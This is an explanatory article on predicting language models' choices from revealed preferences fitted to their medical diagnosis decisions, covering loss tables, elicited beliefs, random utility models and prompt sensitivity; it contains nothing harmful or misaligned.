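# Predicting language model behaviour under new prompts from revealed preferences that fit imperfectly

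## What it means to describe a language model by its revealed preferences

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written prompts. Many of its answers are choices, such as a diagnosis, a purchase, or a recommendation to act or to wait. A model's revealed preferences are the preferences that best account for its choices. Its stated preferences are its answers to direct questions about what it values or how it would weigh one outcome against another. Economists developed the idea of revealed preference for people, and researchers now apply it to language models to describe what the models' choices favour and to predict what the models will do next.

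Fitted preferences are harder to use for predicting a model's choices than for describing them. An evaluator fits the preferences to one batch of prompts but usually cares about the prompts that users will write later. The preferences also leave some of the model's choices unexplained, and how far the evaluator can trust them on new prompts depends more on what caused those unexplained choices than on how many there are.

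### A diagnosis as a choice

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies medical decisions in which a model reads a short description of a patient and answers "ill", "not ill" or "defer", which passes the case to someone else. Answering "ill" is a false alarm if the patient is healthy, and answering "not ill" is a missed diagnosis if the patient has the disease. Deferring has a drawback whether or not the patient is ill, because someone else must do the work.

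A loss function, or cost function, is a table that puts a number on each combination of answer and true state. The numbers in this one are invented:

| Answer | Patient is ill | Patient is not ill |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 0 | 1 |
| "Not ill" | 4 | 0 |
| "Defer" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A utility function carries the same information with the sign reversed, so higher numbers are better. Only the ratios between entries matter, so multiplying every entry by ten changes no decision. In this table, a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral is half as bad as one.

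Expected-utility maximisation means choosing the action whose outcomes, weighted by the chooser's own probabilities, have the highest total value or, equivalently, the lowest expected loss. If the model gives a patient a 30% probability of illness, answering "ill" has an expected loss of 0.7, because there is a 70% chance of a false alarm, with a loss of 1. Answering "not ill" has an expected loss of 1.2, because there is a 30% chance of missing an illness, with a loss of 4. "Defer" always has a loss of 0.5, so it is the best choice here. The same calculation at other probabilities shows that "not ill" is best below 12.5%, "defer" from there up to 50%, and "ill" above 50%.

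To infer revealed preferences, an evaluator reverses this calculation, starting from the answers and looking for the losses that would make them sensible. The answers alone are not enough, because the same answer can follow from very different losses. If a model minimises expected loss and says "ill" rather than "not ill" about a patient whose risk it puts at 20%, it must be treating a missed diagnosis as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. At a risk of 60%, the same answer is compatible with treating the missed diagnosis as the lesser error. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask the model separately for the probability of illness and use the number it reports, the elicited belief, as a stand-in for the belief behind its choice. They then fit the losses with a random utility model, in which each option has a systematic value plus random noise, so the model chooses better options more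 often but not always.

An alternative to fitting costs from a model's choices is to ask the model directly how much worse a missed diagnosis is. Yamin and colleagues did both, and the stated costs matched the models' decisions much less well than the fitted costs.

### From shoppers to language models

The idea of revealed preference began in the study of what consumers buy. Economists had explained purchases by the pleasure that goods bring, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. On this view, a shopper prefers tea to coffee if she buys tea when she could have had coffee, and the economist doesn't need to know what she thinks or feels.

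Choices read this way can contradict one another. If a shopper buys a basket of tea when she could have afforded a basket of coffee, and on another day buys the coffee although the tea costs less, her purchases rank each basket above the other. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit Afriat (1967) with the first exact conditions under which a finite list of purchases fits utility maximisation. Under his theorem, some continuous, concave and increasing utility function accounts for the whole list if and only if the list contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other baskets. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, and anyone with the receipts can check it. Meeting the condition shows that a utility function fits the purchases on the list, but not that the same function will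 fit next year's.

Economists mostly estimate people's preferences, rather than just recording their habits, to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate had hardly varied, past data could not show directly how drivers would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Such predictions assume that preferences stay the same when conditions change. Rawat and Rust also stress that several sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and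 Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a wrongly specified model of choice can bias the estimated preferences and invalidate conclusions about changed conditions.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies Afriat's test to GPT, using 25 budget decisions in each of several domains. It scores GPT by how much the budgets would have to be adjusted to remove every contradiction in its choices. Rawat (2026) reviews this and later work in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* and finds that models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, with results that vary by prompt, model and version. He recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, but warns against reading them as evidence of a stable utility function. Afriat's test also requires prices and a budget, which a prompt doesn't include unless the experimenter writes them in.

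Yamin and colleagues studied decisions under uncertainty rather than shopping baskets. They contrast their approach with the "utility engineering" of Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who asked models to compare outcomes directly, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. A choice among "ill", "not ill" and "defer" has an uncertain outcome, so it depends on the model's probabilities as well as its preferences.

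### A claim about behaviour

This method does not require the model to carry out the calculation or to want anything. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which applies Afriat's condition to household purchases, makes the same point about people. A consumer who passes the test chooses as if she were maximising utility, but does not do so consciously. Yamin and colleagues say that their techniques describe observable behaviour, not internal mechanisms.

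A pattern of choices does not necessarily reflect a desire. Suppose that a model always picks whichever answer comes first in the list, and that the evaluator always lists "defer" first. The fitted preferences will then favour deferral. They describe the model's answers correctly, but they would fail to predict its answers if the evaluator listed a different option first.

Philosophers of economics have argued for decades over whether preferences are anything more than such patterns. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena, as electrons are, against behaviourism, the view that preferences merely re-describe what people do. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that recent philosophical defences of revealed preference theory fail. An evaluator of language models can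 leave the dispute open, but it bears on prediction. A re-description of past answers gives no reason by itself to expect the same pattern under a new prompt. That expectation assumes that something fairly stable in the model produces the answers, whether or not it counts as a preference. Successful prediction under new conditions would be evidence of that stability, but would not show what the stable thing is.

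### Fit, held-out prediction and out-of-distribution prediction

People who say that a set of preferences "describes" a model may have any of three properties in mind.

Fit is how well the estimated preferences match the choices used to estimate them. Yamin and colleagues measure it with a consistency score, the share of decisions that are optimal given the fitted costs and elicited beliefs. The score is slightly inflated because the estimation procedure selects costs to match those same decisions.

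Held-out prediction removes that advantage. The evaluator fits the costs on some of the patients and then predicts the answers for the rest. Accurate predictions show that the costs did not merely absorb accidents of the sample. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% for seven language models choosing between pairs of outcomes. However, results depend heavily on what the researcher asks for. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for a flight, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Those judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they do not contradict the high accuracy on the models' own pairwise choices.

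Out-of-distribution prediction means predicting choices under prompts, tasks or forms of behaviour that differ in kind from those used for the fit. A distribution here is the population from which the cases come. For example, the hospital might add an instruction about costs, or use the model for triage instead of diagnosis. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in economics between testing on new data from the same distribution and testing on data from a different one.

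A method that predicts held-out data well may still predict poorly out of distribution, and evidence from human choices suggests that the two tests can even rank methods in opposite orders. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares predictions of certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people regard as just as good as a given lottery. Flexible machine-learning algorithms beat standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, but the economic models generalised better across domains. This is some encouragement for fitting preferences, since a model of choice with few parameters may be less accurate in its original domain but keep more of its accuracy in new ones. However, the result comes from one application with human subjects and may not hold for language models.

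### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical example shows why fit cannot answer the question. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 patients each, and the fit gives the loss table above for both. Each model's answers match the resulting rule 80 times.

The noisy model makes its errors near the cut-offs, 12.5% and 50%. It always follows the rule for the 60 patients whose probability of illness is well away from both. For the other 40, whose probability is close to one of the cut-offs, it picks at random between the answers on either side of that cut-off, so it gives the rule's answer about 20 times.

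The switching model makes no random errors. On the 60 prompts that contain no number, it follows the fitted rule exactly. On the other 40, which contain a number such as a temperature or a laboratory value, it never defers, and it answers "ill" whenever the probability exceeds 12.5%. Its responses to these 40 prompts differ from the fitted rule only for the 20 patients on whom the fitted rule calls for deferral.

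If the evaluator draws another 100 patients in the same way, both models score about 80% again, so held-out prediction does not distinguish them either. Now the hospital's software starts adding an estimated risk to every description. We assume that this estimate equals the model's own, so its beliefs do not change, and that half of all patients fall in the deferral range.

| Condition | Noisy model | Switching model |
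|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, used for the fit | 80% | 80% |
| New patients, same kind of prompt | about 80% | about 80% |
| A number in every prompt | about 80% | 50% |
| No numbers in any prompt | about 80% | 100% |

All of the switching model's errors now involve calling patients ill when the rule would not have. The 80% figure was not enough to predict this, or the perfect score that removing the numbers would have produced.

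The noisy model's score would also fall, to about 50%, on a ward that sees only borderline patients. The evaluator could have predicted that fall, because errors in a random utility model become more common as the options get closer in expected loss. But the fitted description of the switching model contains nothing about numbers in prompts, so the evaluator can't use it to predict that model's score correctly. A higher score would not have helped, because if none of the original prompts had contained a number, the switching model would have scored 100% on both the fit and the held-out patients and then still dropped to 50%.

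Real models are messier than either of these, but switching is a realistic concern. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's deployment context shifts its preferences substantially, and that the shifts are "structured, not stochastic". They are concentrated in subjective decisions, such as trade-offs between harms, while decisions with an objective anchor stay stable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise separates coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features. In a closer parallel, Yamin and colleagues found that the fitted costs changed when they added a probability to the diagnostic prompt.

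### The sense of "out of distribution" in Yamin and colleagues

Yamin and colleagues ask when a model's revealed preferences are stable enough to have "a degree of 'out of distribution' validity" even though the model does not maximise utility perfectly. Their inner quotation marks are aptly cautious, because they consider only a limited change of conditions. The patients and the three possible answers stay the same, but the prompt includes an addition meant to alter either the model's goals or its beliefs.

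With the invented loss table, each kind of addition to the prompt leads to a definite forecast. If the prompt lowers the loss for deferring from 0.5 to 0.2 and leaves the other losses alone, the answer for a patient at 60% should change from "ill" to "defer", since the expected loss of answering "ill" is 0.4. If the prompt instead supplies a probability of 10% for a patient whom the model had put at 30%, and the losses stay at their original values, the answer should change from "defer" to "not ill". Each forecast assumes that the addition changes only what it is meant to change. The switching model would break that assumption in the second case, because a supplied probability is a number in the prompt.

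A correct forecast on such prompts would show that the separation into costs and beliefs still holds when one of them changes. It would leave open whether the same costs apply to triage, where the decision is different, or to written advice, where the model has no list of answers to choose from.

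## Collecting the model's choices and beliefs

The evaluator first collects the model's answer and its reported probability for each patient. The wording of the prompts can change both.

### Decisions that involve a trade-off

To measure a model's preferences, the evaluator needs decisions in which each answer would be better in one state of the world and worse in another, and in which the model cannot be sure which state holds. Diagnosis from incomplete evidence is one example. A question with a known right answer tests the model's knowledge instead of its preferences.

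The patients must also cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a model must choose between "ill" and "not ill", and every patient has a risk of at least 60%. If the model always answers "ill", the evaluator learns only that the model treats a missed diagnosis as at least two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. It might treat the two errors as equally bad, or the missed diagnosis as a hundred times as bad. Adding patients at 5%, 10% or 20% would narrow this range, because the model would probably switch to "not ill" at some point as the risk fell.

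*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) laid the groundwork for the May study of revealed preferences. It divided the probability scale into 20 equal bands and sampled heart-disease cases roughly evenly from them. Sampling this way helps the fit, but no hospital sees such an even mix of patients, so the consistency score may be different in practice.

Allowing the model to defer lets the evaluator estimate a deferral cost as well. But if the model defers on nearly every patient, as happened in several baseline conditions in the May study, its choices reveal little about how it weighs the two kinds of error.

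### The prompts, patients and models of the May study

Yamin and colleagues give the model a description of a patient and ask for a two-line reply. On the first line, the model states whether it can make a decision, and on the second, it gives the answer it would choose if it had to. They count a "no" on the first line as a deferral. They therefore measure deferral by asking the model whether it can decide, without mentioning that someone else would have to take over the case if it deferred.

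Each prompt also shows an example of the reply format. The example's first line is "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supply a probability or a cost function. Models often copy features of examples, so this difference could explain some of the drop in deferrals when the prompt includes a probability. None of the sensitivity analyses in the appendix varies the example.

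The belief prompt gives the same description and asks for the probability that the patient has the condition, as one number for "No" and another for "Yes". A third prompt, meant to collect the model's stated costs, asks what the relative costs "should be" in a system for diagnosing the condition. A model could give a sensible answer to that question and still decide by other costs, so the poor match between stated and fitted costs does not necessarily mean that models misreport what they do.

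The patients come from four domains:

| Domain | Source of the cases | Question for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Over 100,000 patient encounters at Columbia University Medical Center | Does the patient have moderate or greater structural heart disease? |
| Diabetes | A large US government health survey | Does the person have diabetes or prediabetes? |
| Fever | A clinician's network of probabilities for children | Does the child's temperature meet a stated threshold? |
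| Crying | A clinician's network of probabilities for infants | Does the infant have colic? |

The networks in the last two rows are Bayesian networks, which link symptoms and causes through conditional probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also built networks from the heart and diabetes data, so in all four domains they could compute a reference probability for each patient and compare it with the probability the model reported.

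They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two settings, high and minimal reasoning, which differ in how much the model works through before it answers. They count the two GPT-5 settings as separate models, making four in total. All of the models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Wording, order and forced choice

A model's answer to a single prompt may reflect the layout of the question as much as any preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using surveys of cultural values. They gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reversed the order of the four options and varied whether the model replied with an option's number or its text. These changes significantly altered every model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded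 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human survey data.

In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions. The two letters in each pair differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. The table shows how much the models' preferences shifted when the researchers changed the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Effect size across the six dimensions | Dimensions with a significant effect (p < 0.05) |
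|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each separately | 0.03 to 0.17 | 3 |
| Scale of four, five or six points | 0.03 to 0.09 | 5 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.06 to 0.37 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or not | 0.02 to 0.77 | 3 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Khan and colleagues used one measure for changes with two versions and another for changes with three. Some of the changes may also not be trivial, since an applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably prefer different letters. A change of opinion is harder to defend when only the order of the options differs.

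Repeating the same prompt would not have exposed these effects. Khan and colleagues ran each query three times at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies. Repeated samples show how much answers vary under one wording, so an evaluator has to change the wording to detect its influence. The May study's belief prompt always lists "No" before "Yes", so it cannot show whether the order affected the reported probabilities.

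The usual remedy is to randomise the order and labels of the options, for instance by switching between letters and numbers. The evaluator should also record which version the model saw. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent when the evaluator averages over both orders, even though anyone who knows the order can predict its answers perfectly.

Forcing a choice can have an even larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o places different values on lives in different countries, based on questions with no neutral option. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", it chose it in every comparison. This was not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates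 between lives as Mazeika and colleagues did. But the forced answers would be a poor guide to what GPT-4o does when it can decline to choose. If the model can defer or stay neutral in use, the test should offer the same option.

More recent evidence suggests that some of these inconsistencies shrink as models improve. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts framed the same decision in three ways: acting if the probability was above 33%, weighing a false negative as twice as bad as a false positive, or treating action as accepting a bet at 2:1 odds. An expected-utility maximiser would treat these as the same instruction. The most capable models contradicted themselves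 across the three framings much less than the weaker ones did. This comparison tested only framing, so it does not show that the effect of option order has shrunk too.

### Why beliefs need a separate question

Collecting more of a model's answers does not replace knowing its probabilities. For example, two models might have to answer "ill" or "not ill". The first judges every patient's risk correctly and treats a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false alarm. The second treats the two errors as equally bad but overestimates the odds of illness by a factor of four. If a patient's true risk is 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the second model estimates it at 50% (odds of 1 to 1).

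Both models call a patient ill when the true risk is above 20%, so they agree on every patient. But if a prompt supplied the correct risk, the first model would keep this cut-off and the second would raise its cut-off to 50%. To predict the effect of such a prompt, an evaluator needs to know which model is which, and cannot tell from their answers alone.

Researchers have found that asking people for a belief can influence what they then choose. In February, Yamin and colleagues avoided this by asking the model for its belief and its decision in separate contexts, so that it could not see one reply while giving the other. In a shared conversation, a model might pick an answer that matches the number it has just written, which would make it look more consistent than it is.

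When a model reasons at length before answering, a probability it reports in a separate context may differ from the one it had reached when it made its decision. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning about a case, then split the conversation into several branches and asked for beliefs independently in each. They found that beliefs change meaningfully over the course of the reasoning.

### Testing whether reported beliefs could guide the decisions

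In the February paper, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a rational agent could hold the reported probabilities as its real beliefs and still make the model's decisions. The evaluator does not need to know the agent's costs to run these tests. They used the same four models and medical domains as the May study, with 200 cases per domain and five repetitions of each case.

The belief-sufficiency test checks whether the model's decision reflects any information about the true outcome that its reported probability leaves out. Suppose a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, then answers "ill" for 40% of those who turn out to be ill but only 10% of those who are healthy. Its answers separate the two groups better than its reports do, so it must have used information missing from the reports. Formally, the action *a* should be independent of the true state *θ* given the reported probability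 *p*.

All 16 combinations of model and domain failed a strict version of this test. To see how much the failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict each answer from the reported probability, and another to predict it from both that probability and the true outcome. Adding the outcome improved the predictions by less than 1% in four combinations, and by 23% in the worst, DeepSeek on fever.

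A failure can occur even when the report is complete. A model might be especially cautious with elderly patients, who are also more often ill, so its answers would track the outcome for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues therefore gave both programs the clinical details and repeated the comparison. The gains were mostly smaller but remained statistically significant in 12 combinations, which they interpret as inconsistency that the context does not explain. This interpretation is doubtful because the model saw only the clinical details, so the outcome should add nothing once a program has made full use of them. The gains may remain only because the programs did not fully use those details.

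The monotonicity test checks whether, as the reported probability rises, "ill" becomes more common relative to both "not ill" and "defer", and "defer" becomes more common relative to "not ill". Yamin and colleagues grouped the cases by reported probability and counted the pairs of groups in which the trend significantly reversed. This version of the test assumes that the ratio between two answers does not depend on whether a third is available.

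For "ill" against "not ill", only Llama on diabetes had any reversals, which occurred in half of the comparisons. Reversals involving deferral were more common, reaching 20% to 33% of comparisons in the worst cases. GPT-5 at high reasoning had no reversals in any domain.

Passing only one of these tests proves little, since a model that chose at random and reported random probabilities would pass the belief-sufficiency test. Its answers and reports would carry no information about the patient. Passing both tests is more informative. A later version of the paper proves that if the data meet the sufficiency condition and a more general form of monotonicity, some agent that maximises noisy expected utility could hold exactly the reported beliefs and make exactly the observed choices, although this does not prove that the model is such an agent.

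The February paper also tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, regardless of its decisions. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 30% before knowing a test result, the 30% should equal the average of the risks it would report after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a conventional statistical predictor did. The models whose beliefs best matched their decisions did not consistently follow it more closely, so an evaluator cannot infer one kind of coherence from the other.

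Evidence from outside medicine is also fairly encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compares models' decisions about work contracts with the chances of success they report, and finds the decisions approximately rational. The standard for rationality was lenient, since it required only that a model prefer more profit to less.

### How errors in the reports affect the fitted costs

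A rational agent's probability of illness does not depend on the cost of a wrong diagnosis. To test whether the models' reported probabilities do, Yamin and colleagues added a cost function to the belief prompt in the May study. They measured the root-mean-square change in the reported probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the variation between repeats of the standard prompt. They then refitted the costs using the new beliefs and the decisions that the models had made with the same cost function in the prompt.

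| Model | Deviation between repeats | Deviation with a cost function added | Median change in the fitted ratio of missed-diagnosis cost to false-alarm cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Adding the cost function to the prompt changed GPT-5's reported beliefs only slightly more than repeating the question did. Llama's reported beliefs changed about twice as much as they did between repeats, and its fitted ratio changed the most of any model's. Adding the cost function also worsened belief sufficiency for every model except Llama, and the monotonicity results were mixed. Yamin and colleagues therefore used beliefs from the standard prompt in their main analysis.

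In the February data, Llama's probabilities for diabetes varied by only 0.04 between repeats, but changed by about 0.25 when Yamin and colleagues added a sentence saying how they would score the report. An evaluator who had only repeated the standard prompt would have thought these beliefs unusually stable. The February paper also cites an experiment in which over half of the human subjects failed a related test of whether beliefs stay the same when the stakes change.

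Random errors in the reports affect the fitted costs much less. In the May study, Yamin and colleagues added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which moved the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, and refitted the costs. The median cost ratios for the baseline prompt changed by at most 1% to 2.5%. This is a mild test, because the noise is only about half as large as the variation they had measured between repeats. In a better test, which used the real variation, they asked for each belief five times and fitted the costs to the average. The ratios changed by less than 2%.

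Neither analysis accounts for a systematic gap between the beliefs a model reports and the beliefs it acts on. Suppose a model treats both errors as equally bad but always reports odds of illness four times lower than those it uses. It would call patients ill whenever it reported at least a 20% chance of illness, and we would wrongly infer from the fit that it treats a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging five reports would reduce the noise but not this bias. The model could also pass the belief-sufficiency and monotonicity tests, because its reports would still contain all the information it used and rank the patients correctly.

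To rely less on any single report, Smolin and Wilder treated the belief as a hidden number that all 16 outputs reflect imperfectly. They inferred it from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the cases well, with concordance scores of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that reported probabilities are relatively good measurements of this hidden belief, especially in those models. But they assume that the reports are centred on the hidden belief. If a model consistently understated its probabilities, the estimated belief would largely be understated too.

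An evaluator can partly check a model's reported probabilities by telling it the probability above which it should act, because the evaluator then doesn't have to infer how bad the model considers each kind of error. If the model reports 40% but declines to act when told to act above 33%, either it acted on a different probability or it did not follow the instruction. The same mismatch across many cut-offs and framings would suggest that the model isn't acting on the probability it reports, unless it is reluctant to act in general. The evaluator can test for this reluctance by rewording the task so that the cautious answer requires action.

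## Fitting a preference model to the choices

Once the evaluator has a choice and a reported probability for each patient, they fit the preferences by finding the costs that make the observed choices most probable. This requires a formula that turns costs into choice probabilities and includes an assumption about why the model does not always choose the best option. Different assumptions can fit the same choices equally well but give different predictions for a new prompt.

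### From costs to choice probabilities

Yamin and colleagues use three costs: c_FP for a false alarm (a false positive), c_FN for a missed diagnosis (a false negative) and c_defer for a deferral. A correct answer has zero cost. The table shows the expected loss of each answer when the model puts the probability of illness at p. The last column uses the invented costs from earlier, c_FP = 1, c_FN = 4 and c_defer = 0.5.

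| Answer | Expected loss | Expected loss at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | (1 − p) × c_FP | 0.6 |
| "Not ill" | p × c_FN | 1.6 |
| "Defer" | c_defer | 0.5 |

A model that always minimised expected loss would defer on this patient, whose risk lies between the cut-offs of 12.5% and 50% worked out earlier.

Real models are less consistent, so Yamin and colleagues' random utility model adds a random term to the loss of each option in each decision. It stands for anything that affected the choice other than the costs and the belief. They assume that these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one tail longer than the other. This assumption leads to a simple formula, which statisticians call the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers call the softmax:

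P(answer) = exp(−expected loss of that answer / β) ÷ the sum of the same term over all three answers

The parameter β sets the amount of noise. With β = 1, the terms for the patient at p = 0.4 are exp(−0.6) = 0.55 for "ill", exp(−1.6) = 0.20 for "not ill" and exp(−0.5) = 0.61 for "defer". Dividing each term by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. Deferring is only slightly more probable than "ill" because its expected loss is only 0.1 lower.

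Yamin and colleagues estimate the costs from the model's answers by maximum likelihood. For any candidate costs, the formula gives the probability of the model's actual answer for each patient. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a numerical search finds the costs that maximize it.

For example, suppose a model answers "not ill" for a patient with a 5% chance of illness, "defer" for one with a 40% chance and "ill" for one with an 80% chance. These are the best answers under the costs above. Under those costs, the three answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.56, so the likelihood is 0.11. With costs ten times as large, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.95, and the likelihood is 0.66. Now suppose the model defers on a fourth patient, who also has an 80% chance of illness. This is a mistake under both sets of costs, but it has a probability of 0.41 under the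 smaller costs and only 0.05 under the larger ones. The likelihood of all four answers is 0.047 under the smaller costs and 0.031 under the larger ones, so the smaller costs fit better.

### What the size of the costs measures

Multiplying every penalty by ten leaves the cut-offs at 12.5% and 50% but makes the choices less random. For the patient at 40%, the probabilities become about 0.27 for "ill", almost 0 for "not ill" and 0.73 for "defer".

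The formula depends only on each cost divided by β. Costs of 10, 40 and 5 with β = 1 therefore give the same probabilities as costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 with β = 0.1, and the two sets can't be distinguished however many patients are included. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting β to 1 and report only the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP, which can be estimated from the data. The overall size of the fitted costs then reflects the noise level. Large costs mean that the model follows its rule closely, not that it treats the outcomes as more serious.

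The consistency score depends only on which answer has the lowest expected loss, so it uses only the ratios of the costs. To predict how often the model will defer, an evaluator also needs the size of the costs and must assume that the new prompt leaves the noise unchanged. Both sets of costs above make "defer" the best answer at 40%, but the predicted rate of deferring is 45% with one set and 73% with the other.

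The size of the costs is meaningless when a model follows some rule perfectly. The likelihood then keeps rising as the costs grow, so it has no maximum, and the search stops at an arbitrary point. For example, GPT-5 at high reasoning reached 100% consistency when the prompt included its own reported probability. The ratios of the costs are also less certain than usual, because any cut-off between the same two neighbouring patients fits equally well.

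When a model almost always defers, its deferral cost is also hard to estimate. The fit pushes the ratio of the deferral cost to the false-alarm cost towards zero. Once the ratio is low enough that the model defers on every patient in the sample, lowering it further barely changes the predictions for those patients. The fit is therefore little help in predicting how tempting a case would have to be before the model stopped deferring.

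Yamin and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals for their estimates by bootstrapping, which means refitting the costs to many random resamples of the data. These intervals account for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for the possibility that the softmax is the wrong formula.

### Other ways to model the errors

The softmax concentrates errors among answers with similar expected losses. It also assumes that the odds between two answers do not depend on whether a third is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the smaller losses, "ill" is about 2.7 times as probable as "not ill" at 40%, so if the evaluator removed the option to defer, the formula would predict 73% "ill" and 27% "not ill". The second line of the May study's prompt requires a forced choice even when the model defers, so the study's answers can be used to check this prediction.

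Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, model the noise differently. They present each pair of outcomes in both orders, make the model answer "A" or "B", and pool the answers to estimate how often it prefers each outcome. They then fit a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one decision to the next. It follows a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the outcomes vary independently:

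P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in mean utility and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the better one 92% of the time. If one of the standard deviations is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%. Because each outcome has its own variance, the formula can describe a model that is erratic about some outcomes and steady about others, whereas the softmax applies one noise level to every option.

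Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, so their preference model has 500 means and 500 variances. None of these numbers predicts how a language model would rank a 501st outcome. But the three costs in the medical model give a prediction for a patient at any probability. Because the fit uses pooled answers, it treats a tendency to choose the first option as a small difference in means or a large variance.

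Other preference models add a specific kind of decision error, such as a lapse, which is a choice unrelated to the costs. If lapses occur at a rate λ and the language model then picks uniformly at random, each of the three answers has probability (1 − λ) times its softmax probability, plus λ/3.

Including a lapse rate can change the fitted costs considerably. With costs of 10, 40 and 5, the softmax gives the answer "not ill" a probability of less than one in a quadrillion for a patient with a 95% chance of being ill. A single such answer among a thousand patients would force the fit to shrink the costs, and it would then predict too many errors on borderline patients. With a lapse rate of 3%, the same answer has a probability of about 1%, so the fit doesn't have to shrink the costs.

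A repetition term makes the previous answer more attractive. It matters only when a language model makes several decisions in one conversation, so an evaluator can avoid the effect by starting a new conversation for each patient. A limit on planning makes the chooser ignore consequences beyond a certain number of steps, which matters in tasks where one decision leads to another.

| Model of errors | Source of the errors | Where it predicts most errors |
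|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Random noise of the same size for every option | Options with similar expected losses |
| Thurstonian | Random variation in the utility of each outcome | Outcomes with similar means or high variances |
| Lapses | Choices unrelated to the costs | At the same rate in easy and hard cases |
| Repetition | A pull towards the previous answer | Decisions where the best answer has just changed |
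| Short planning | Neglect of later consequences | Tasks where the important consequences come late |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reviews attempts to infer an agent's preferences together with its limited planning and other biases. It notes that the usual assumption of random noise can fail for people because they depart from rationality in systematic ways. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, a model that allows only for random noise will treat the mistake as a preference.

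### Reading preferences from a single token

An evaluator normally infers the value of each option from the choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster instead read these values directly from seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated preferences from repeated answers. All 12 models answered without reasoning first in the main experiment.

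A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(logit / temperature), where the temperature is an adjustable setting. If the whole answer is a single token, "A" or "B", this rule is the random utility model described above, with the logits as the values of the options and the temperature as the noise level. Economists call this version the conditional logit.

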